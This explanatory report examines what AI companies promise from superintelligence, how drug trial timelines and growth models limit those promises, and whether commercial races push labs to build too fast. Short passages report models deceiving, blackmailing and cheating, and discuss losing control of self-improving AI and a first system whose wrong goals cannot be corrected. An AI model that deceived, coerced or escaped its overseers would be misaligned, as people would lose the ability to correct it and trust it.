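# The Promised Benefits of Superintelligence and the Commercial Incentives to Build It Fast

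## What superintelligence means and what the companies building it promise

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Several of the world's largest technology companies say they are trying to build it. Their leaders expect it to cure diseases, speed up science and make the world much richer. Some of the same leaders warn that losing control of AI or misusing it could kill or disempower a large part of humanity, but they are still trying to build superintelligence quickly.

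One explanation is the commercial incentive to be first. If superintelligence is worth as much as the companies say, the first to build it stands to gain enormously, but a company in a hurry has less time to make its systems safe.

### The terms

The nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and some business contracts use a financial one. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that people often use AGI to mean an AI that can match human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond that.

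The word "superintelligence" now has a second meaning in Washington. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers the whole executive branch but does not change the legal definition. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set, so a spam filter probably counts. The companies claim far more when they use "superintelligence", written as one word. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and some federal web pages use both terms.

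In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" instead. He defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

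Much of the power in this picture comes from the number and speed of the copies, more than from how clever each one is. Amodei adds that the copies may have to wait for physical processes or slower software. This limit matters a good deal for medicine and economic growth, where much of the work happens in clinics and factories.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. As developers add compute and training tasks, models get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more than a decade of evidence supported this pattern by June 2026. He and his co-founders were among the first to document it, and he concedes that it may not continue. While it does, a company that can pay for more compute can expect a better model,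 whereas in most research more money doesn't reliably bring better results.

Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which then builds better AI still. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI head Sam Altman called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version" of this, distinct from a system that rewrites its own code without human involvement. The attraction is that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, each new generation of AI would arrive much sooner. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg reported "glimpses" of the company's systems improving themselves, slowly for now. By late 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried. Giella quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over fully unconstrained self-improvement.

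Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Altman's example of a failure is the social media feed, whose algorithm is extremely good at keeping people scrolling but bad for what they want over the long term. Suleyman uses "alignment" to mean making a system care enough about humans not to harm them, and "containment" to mean securing and controlling it. He argues that a system that keeps improving needs both forever, and says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee that.

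Amodei attributes the difficulty to how models are trained, which is closer to growing something than to building it. Developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in their models. He rejects the view that disaster is inevitable, or even probable, on theoretical grounds alone, but he still considers misalignment a real risk.

### What models could do by late 2026

In early 2026 Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. By June, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Four years earlier, models could barely produce a coherent line. Amodei reported similar gains in fields from biology to law. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that AI could endanger banks, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks.

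In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing at a drastic speed since roughly the summer. He sells AI models, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm, but he gave this speed as a reason for his own industry to slow down.

### Where the idea came from

The expectation that AI will build better AI is much older than today's AI companies. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described it in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.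 Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step of Good's argument is hard to dispute. A machine that beats every human at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one at least about as easy to find. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get more capable, the process slows down instead. Good's definition does not establish which would happen, and people who accept his first step still disagree about the rest.

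In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) also urged speed, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes how companies build AI today.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make "superintelligence" the usual term. His 2014 book of that name defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom focused mostly on Good's condition about control. He argued that the first project to build such a system might pull so far ahead that no rival could stop it, and that if the system's goals were wrong, people might not get a second chance to correct them. The lead that worried Bostrom could look extremely profitable to an investor.

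### What the companies promise

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and Microsoft have announced efforts to build superintelligence.

- OpenAI: Altman expects AI to speed up science and raise productivity until, in the 2030s, intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant".
- Anthropic: Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, greatly accelerate economic growth and usher in a renaissance of democracy and freedom.
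- Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, who heads the company, sees superintelligent AI as the ultimate tool for accelerating scientific discovery.
- Meta: Zuckerberg promises everyone a "personal superintelligence" that knows them deeply and helps them achieve their own goals.
- Microsoft: Suleyman promises a "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control and brings an AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical care everywhere and plentiful clean energy.

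All five expect faster progress in science. They differ more over who should direct the technology. Zuckerberg contrasts Meta with unnamed others in the industry who, he says, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". That description does not fit Altman, who wants to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Suleyman would restrict the systems themselves to particular domains and limit their autonomy, because he thinks this would make them easier to align and contain.

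The leaders offer little evidence for their promises. Altman mentions scientists who say AI has made them two or three times more productive, but this is their own estimate of their productivity, not a count of discoveries. Otherwise he mostly extrapolates, arguing that robots could build more robots and data centres could help build more data centres until the cost of intelligence fell to near the cost of electricity.

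Suleyman cites a result from Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges. Human doctors solved about 20% at best and needed many more expensive tests. But these were cases on paper, and a correct diagnosis helps only where a treatment exists.

Each leader also attaches conditions. Altman says abundance requires "good governance", and Amodei says the cures require people to use AI carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If he is right, building faster adds risk, because these precautions take time.

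### The argument from large benefits to unsafe speed

The commercial explanation for the companies' haste has three steps:

1. The benefits of superintelligence would be very large.
2. Being the first to build it is therefore worth a great deal to a company.
3. Companies therefore go faster than is safe.

The size of the benefits would depend partly on how much of the work of curing a disease or growing an economy is thinking, which AI could speed up, and how much is trials, construction and waiting. The companies' record on predictions with specific dates also gives some idea of how far to trust their promises.

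A technology can benefit humanity without earning much profit for the company that makes it. A cheap cure, for example, may be worth far more to patients than to its seller. Altman's forecast of intelligence "too cheap to meter" is in tension with the idea that whoever sells it first will make a fortune. If rivals can match a new model within months, competition will shift most of the gain to customers. The usual reply, which goes back to Good, is that if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow into one that nobody can close.

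Companies' statements to investors, and the prices investors will pay, show which of these outcomes people with money expect. In an early 2026 essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", a passage Quartz highlighted in its coverage.

The claim about unsafe speed is the hardest to test because nobody knows what speed is safe. Economic models can show when a company would rationally and knowingly take a dangerous risk. How companies behave is better evidence, especially what they do when caution would delay them and how they respond to proposals to slow down together.

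Amodei also wrote in September that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might. Suleyman describes a collective action problem in which less safe systems may be able to develop faster. He also says Microsoft rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", but Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), reported the launch of his team as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in "an expensive and crowded race".

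Such statements deserve some weight, because executives rarely volunteer that their industry's incentives are dangerous. But the executives also have an interest in making them, since a company that warns about its rivals' carelessness also advertises its own care. Quartz read Amodei's essay partly as a positioning statement, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that would benefit it. He replies that if a careful company succeeds commercially, others may have to compete with it on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

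Companies can have reasons other than profit to hurry, so their speed alone doesn't prove that commerce is the cause. Amodei argues that if companies like his do not build the technology, authoritarian powers may end up controlling it, and people will go without its benefits. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. Anyone who believes that AI could soon cure most diseases has a reason to move fast even if there is no money in it.

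## The promise to cure most diseases within five to ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that once powerful AI exists, his "country of geniuses" will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He started out as a biologist and says he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would be the most effective way to speed up medical research.

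In 2024 Amodei counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. That would put the cures between about 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he again gave a range of 5 to 10 years, this time counting from the present, which gives the same dates. The forecast now assumes that powerful AI is here or very close.

Hassabis went further in a 2025 interview with CBS News, saying the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. According to the description of a June 2026 interview by Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, he still expects AI to help cure every disease within a decade. Hassabis also told CBS that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the years to months or even weeks. But ten years is roughly how long the whole process up to approval takes,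 and most of that time is spent testing the drug in people, which faster design would not shorten.

### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of something its "marginal return". An air force that is short of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. Where something else is scarce, extra intelligence adds little until somebody finds a way around the shortage.

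Amodei acknowledges several limits on how fast biology can advance. Cells take days or weeks to grow. Animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years, or decades if the outcome is slow to appear. Good data are scarce because so much happens at once in a living body that it is hard to isolate any one effect. Regulation and bureaucracy slow trials further. He expects AI to get around some of these limits over time, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires a live animal.

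He still expects a large speed-up because he thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that comes from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. The long delay suggests that they lacked insight, since the clue was already available. Amodei adds that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AIs could work on them in parallel. He imagines each AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and analyses the results.

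He guesses that all this would speed up major discoveries at least tenfold. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because running many experiments side by side does not make any one of them finish sooner.

The CRISPR story is decent evidence that smarter researchers would have saved time, but it doesn't show how much, and Amodei himself calls the tenfold figure a guess. In 1990 the bacterial immune system was one odd fact among thousands, and following up all of them would have required laboratories as well as ideas. Scientists who make several big discoveries may be unusually clever, or they may have benefited from the money and staff that came with the first one.

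Other people think Amodei is too cautious. They argue that if AI keeps improving AI, the systems may become far smarter than any Nobel Prize winner and find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI probably will keep getting smarter, but that the benefit will shrink as shortages of things other than intelligence become the main limit on progress.

### From a target to an approved drug

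A new drug usually begins with a target, most often a protein that seems to drive the disease. Chemists look for molecules that change how the target behaves and test the promising ones in cells and animals. Trials in people follow, normally in three phases. Then a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

The durations below come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. The success rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data for 2014 to 2023.

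| Stage | Purpose | Average time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Check safety and find a dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase II | See whether the drug seems to work in patients | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase III | Confirm benefit and safety in a larger group | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Regulator's review | Decide whether to allow sale | 1.3 years | 92% |

Multiplying the four success rates gives 6.7%, so about one drug in fifteen that enters phase I reaches patients. Norstella points out that companies drop some of the others for commercial rather than scientific reasons, because the drugs are unlikely to earn back their cost in a crowded market.

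Suppose that discovery takes 4 years and that trials and review take 8, for a total of 12. These round numbers are close to real ones. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a median of 5.1 years from a company's first financing to its first trial and 7.9 years from there to approval, though its sample was only a handful of companies.

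If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the 4 years of discovery shrink to 0.4 and the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, which is 30% less. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years, because speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it also applies to whole economies.

On these numbers, a drug whose discovery began in December 2026 would reach patients in the spring of 2035. That is well past Amodei's five-year mark but within his ten years. It leaves time for only one attempt, and with a 6.7% success rate, most attempts fail.

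The success rate matters so much because it affects how many rounds of testing researchers need to find a drug that works. If they tested five drugs against a disease at the same time, each with a 6.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.067)⁵, or about 29%. If they started again with five new drugs whenever all five failed, they would need 3.4 rounds on average. If AI doubled each drug's chance, they would need 1.9.

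| | Length of a round | Average number of rounds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 years | 3.4 | 41 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 8.4 years | 3.4 | 29 years |
| Success rate doubled | 12 years | 1.9 | 23 years |
| Both | 8.4 years | 1.9 | 16 years |

In this example, doubling the success rate helps more than making discovery ten times faster. The example exaggerates the waits, because most failures come before the eight years are up and companies start new rounds before earlier ones end. Correcting for this would also narrow the gap between the two middle rows. Even with both improvements, the average wait in the example is 16 years, which is too long for Amodei's forecast.

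Trying many more drugs at once is one way to do better. Fifty candidates with a 6.7% chance each would give a 97% chance of at least one success in a single round. This is roughly what Amodei means by "massive parallelization", but it would take ten times as many trials, with proportionally more patients, clinics and money.

### What AI has delivered so far

The best-known success is AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape. AlphaFold 2 could predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with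 DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up many drugs.

Predicting a protein's shape is an early step in making a drug, though. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs inside Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021 to use such predictions to develop medicines. Its newer system also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs said the system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how molecules fit into proteins. That month Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November, it was still moving its first drugs "towards clinical trials".

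Rentosertib has got much further. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's own paper, reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from target to preclinical candidate. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

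The main evidence that the drug works is a phase IIa trial in China, which Insilico's researchers published in 2025. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the researchers randomly divided 71 patients into four groups of about equal size. Three groups took different doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks and the fourth took a placebo. All patients could continue their normal medicines. The researchers measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to a patient.

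This is a promising result for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have moved the average a lot, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a phase III trial in September. The trial will compare the drug with placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. AI may have shortened the discovery of rentosertib by one and a half to three and a half years, but this trial alone will take about three years.

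By October 2026 the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. In a separate trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 14% on the rival drug Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA is expected to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

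It is doubtful that zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using machine learning and physics simulations to search more than 13,000 compounds for one that would block a known target. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's head of research declines to call it the first AI drug. He also dates the compound to 2020, so a very effective drug will have taken about seven years to get from discovery to a regulatory decision.

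Another candidate, an asthma antibody called GB-0895 that its maker says it "optimized using AI", is in two phase III trials, with main results due in late 2028 or early 2029. Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics, for example, used AI to find a candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but it never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

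Some of the best clinical evidence for AI comes from its use in reading X-rays. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women screened for breast cancer in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain this difference. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

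This trial was far larger than rentosertib's, and hospitals could use the system soon. But the system finds cancers earlier rather than curing them, and the published results do not show whether fewer women died.

### Can AI make trials faster too?

The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* gives this figure and the industry's name for the trend, "Eroom's law" ("Moore" backwards, after Moore's law about improvements in computer chips). The decline continued while biologists gained gene sequencing, automated laboratories and much faster computers, so better research tools alone have evidently not been enough to stop it.

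Trial results for AI-discovered drugs fit this history fairly well. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a study of 75 such drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Close to 90% of those that finished phase I succeeded, compared with 40% to 65% for drugs in the past. In phase II about 40% succeeded, no better than the historical average in that study. If the phase I advantage lasted and nothing else changed, the 6.7% in the earlier calculation would rise to about 13%, which would already be the doubling in the table.

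This early advantage may not last. Bender and colleagues, whom the same review cites, object that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A good result in phase I mostly means that people can tolerate the drug. Phase II is the main test of whether the drug acts on the right target, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if the target is wrong. Bilodeau also warns that the advantage might not hold up in later testing.

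Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. An average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients a trial needs does fall with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many. He also points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months to approve, and thinks that about one year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work really well.

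If he is right about that, each round in the earlier calculation would take 0.4 years for discovery and one year for trials. Researchers could then complete seven rounds in ten years and learn from each. Most of the disagreement about his forecast is therefore about whether one-year trials could become normal.

The vaccines are a favourable example because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the two groups, and because governments paid for factories before they knew the results. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, so even an excellent drug to prevent it would take years to show an effect. Safety testing also requires a minimum number of people, however well the drug works. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000. Regulators often accept less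 certainty for a deadly disease, but they are less likely to accept it for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

Amodei also suggests that AI could make trials fail less often by predicting what a drug will do in people. Researchers are already working on this with small devices that contain living human cells and mimic an organ, and with "digital twins", computer models of an organ or a patient. Better predictions could save a lot of money, since failed drugs account for about three quarters of the cost of developing new ones. But regulators will rely on such a model only once it has correctly predicted the results of real trials, and collecting that evidence would take time even for I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine.

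Some of the waiting could be eliminated without AI. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes that a combined phase II and III trial takes 37 months, based on a trial in ALS, whereas the two phases in sequence typically take 6.7 years. The difference is about 3.6 years, the same as a tenfold speed-up in discovery saves in the example above. The FDA's accelerated approval route, which lets a drug be sold based on early signs of benefit, shortens development by about three years.

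A drug also has to reach patients after approval. Even if Amodei is right that medicine does this well compared with other technologies, tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, though doctors have been able to cure it for decades.

### Could narrower AI do the same?

All the medical results above came from specialised systems. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules, and the Swedish screening system reads mammograms. Neither can write software or run a company, and nobody worries about losing control of them. If systems like these can deliver most of the medical benefits, the hope of curing disease is a weak reason to hurry towards superintelligence. Suleyman's plan to limit Microsoft's systems to particular domains, such as medicine, reflects similar reasoning.

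Amodei agrees that AlphaFold is "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", but he takes it as a sign of what broader systems could do. A narrow tool speeds up one step, and scientists must still decide which disease to study, which protein to target and how to interpret surprising results. His virtual biologist would do all of that, and could also build new specialised tools like AlphaFold without waiting for people to invent them. This is a serious argument, because choosing the wrong target is one of the main reasons drugs fail, and scientists cannot tell from a protein's predicted shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

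The two approaches are already merging. Isomorphic Labs describes combining its specialised models with AI agents that reason about biological systems. This combination might give researchers much of what Amodei wants from a virtual biologist without requiring a system that outperforms people at everything. Narrow systems are not always safe, though, since a tool that is good at designing medicines may also help someone design a poison.

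The evidence so far supports a more modest promise than Amodei's or Hassabis's. Specialised AI can shorten the discovery of some drugs by a few years and help doctors find more cancers. Curing most diseases by 2036 would require much more, including far better choices of drug targets and much shorter trials. Broadly capable AI might well help with both, but the medical case for going from AI that matches the best biologists to AI that far exceeds them is weaker. By Amodei's reasoning, each further gain in intelligence would help biology less than the one before, because even a much smarter system would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to get better.

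## The promise of much faster economic growth

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that with powerful AI, gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces, might grow by a sustained 10 to 20% a year. The essay appeared on 26 January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

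Amodei writes only that such growth "may be possible", and he refers readers back to *Machines of Loving Grace*. There, in a passage that the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, he called growth of 20% a year in the developing world "a dream scenario". Poor countries can grow very quickly by adopting technology that richer countries already have. Several in East Asia did so in the twentieth century, reaching about 12% in their best years. Rich countries have to invent most of the technology they add. By 2026 Amodei was writing about the economy in general, not just poor countries.

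Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. The rate barely changed with electrification, antibiotics or the internet, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out. Amodei's range would be a break with all of that:

| Growth per year | Time for the economy to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
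| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

Economists who study the question usually call growth above 30% "explosive".

### Why some economists think it is possible

Economists generally trace long-run growth to new ideas. A better way of making steel can spread to every steelworks in the world, because one factory's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. More researchers find more ideas, ideas raise output, and the extra output can pay for more research. This feedback loop is currently weak because more funding cannot quickly increase the number of people able to do research.

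In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argues that the loop used to be stronger. For most of the past 10,000 years, higher output meant more food, so the population grew and had more ideas, and growth sped up. In the late nineteenth century richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer increased the population, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. AI could restore the link, since an economy can use extra output to build more computers. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

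Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the argument into two equations, in which ^ means "to the power of":

Output: Y = A × K^β

Ideas: growth rate of A = c × I^λ ÷ A^φ

Y is output, and K is the stock of everything productive that an economy can build. This includes the AI that does the work, so the equations have no separate term for workers. A is total factor productivity, the usual measure of technical progress, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. I is the amount spent on research, and c is a constant. A low λ means that researchers get in each other's way when more of them work at once. A high φ means that ideas quickly get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

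Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Suppose the economy doubles its research effort. Technology improves faster until ideas become so much harder to find that progress falls back to its old rate. By then A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). Doubling K as well multiplies output by another 2^β, for a total of 2^(λ/φ + β). If that exponent is above 1, output more than doubles. The economy can then more than double its inputs in the next round, and each round goes faster than the one before.

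Erdil and Besiroglu put λ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy, based on earlier work on how much harder ideas have become to find. If a second factory with the same machines and the same AI workers produces as much as the first, β is 1. The sum of β and λ/φ is then 1.32, and doubling all the inputs multiplies output by about 2.5. Growth would accelerate with any β above 0.68, because the sum would exceed 1.

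Today people do most of the work, and capital's weight in production is only about 0.3. The sum is 0.62, so doubling capital and research multiplies output by about 1.5. Each round of reinvestment therefore raises output by a smaller proportion than the last, which fits the steady growth of the past 150 years fairly well.

In the accelerating version of the growth model, output becomes infinite on a definite date. Shortages of land, energy or materials would limit a real economy well before then. The equations can show that growth would speed up, but they are a poor guide to how fast it could eventually get.

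Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could become explosive without new ideas if AI workers are cheap enough to build. A common estimate puts the brain's computing at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at 2023 prices a year of that much computing cost about $15,000. An economy that built AI workers at this price, each as productive as an average American, would grow by more than 30% a year if it saved and invested a fifth of its income, as many Western countries have done. But this assumes that the software is as efficient as the brain and that AI can do every job in the economy.

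They consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for things made by humans. They find none decisive, and think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 are "about even".

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, turns similar reasoning into a simulation of the world economy in *GATE* (2025). In the simulation, investment pays for chips and research, AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth could pass 20% a year once AI could do just 30% of work tasks, and 30% a year once it could do roughly 50 to 70%. They then assumed that investors were uncertain, displaced workers couldn't change jobs, and AI companies kept only part of the value of their research. Growth still reached 12%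 a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

The simulation's starting settings also produced growth of 23% in 2027. In 2025, Potlogea and Ho called this extremely unlikely, and with 2027 a month away, they appear to be right. Under the same settings, the world would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the total budget announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho suspect that the world is investing too little, but concede that investors may see obstacles the simulation omits.

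The simulation leaves out a lot. A single planner decides all investment for everyone's benefit, so companies do not compete. Physical work differs from office work only in how much computing it takes to automate. But growth would be faster if the simulation also included what AI might do for research in other fields.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies that omitted effect. In its model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation elsewhere, growth accelerates to a "singularity" within six years. Bottlenecks, the steps that AI does not speed up, do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but they may delay it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists work on how a singularity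 might be delayed even after AI takes over research, because researchers can only do so much in parallel. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, λ represents this problem.

### Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1% in ten years

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, published a much lower estimate that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He relied on a standard result. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them. Acemoglu put the share at 4.6% and the saving at 14.4%:

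0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Acemoglu's estimate is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much.

Acemoglu got the 4.6% by multiplying two numbers. A study of what language models could do in 2023 estimated that about a fifth of work was exposed to AI, and he assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that work within ten years. The 23% came from research on computer vision, not language models. He based the saving on experiments in which people used early chatbots to write documents or answer customers' questions.

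Progress in AI has made the first of these inputs out of date. In 2023, chatbots could help with a document. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. The survey did not measure the amount of work, but its result makes 4.6% look very low for the whole decade to 2034. The savings on individual tasks have probably grown too, though the evidence on finished products is weaker.

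If AI instead cut the cost of a fifth of all tasks by 30%, productivity would rise by 6% over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year. If it halved the cost of half of all tasks, the gain would be 25%, or 2.3 points a year. Growth in the United States would then exceed 4%, which would be highly unusual for a rich country but still less than half of Amodei's lower figure.

Acemoglu's method counts savings on existing work but leaves out new discoveries, because he doubted that AI would produce many important ones within ten years. Changing the inputs would not fix this omission, which matters because the argument for explosive growth depends on such discoveries. His estimate is therefore better evidence about the effects of AI as an office tool than about the effects of a "country of geniuses".

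*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) collects many forecasts that fall in between, along with their assumptions. Goldman Sachs, which excluded outdoor and physical work, expected AI to raise US productivity by 15% over roughly ten years, or about 1.4 points a year. In a more optimistic scenario by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, productivity rises by 18% over ten years and growth also becomes permanently faster by one point, so output nearly doubles in 20 years.

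### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks whole economies behave much like drug development, where slow trials limit the benefit of faster discovery. He calls the steps that hold everything else back "weak links".

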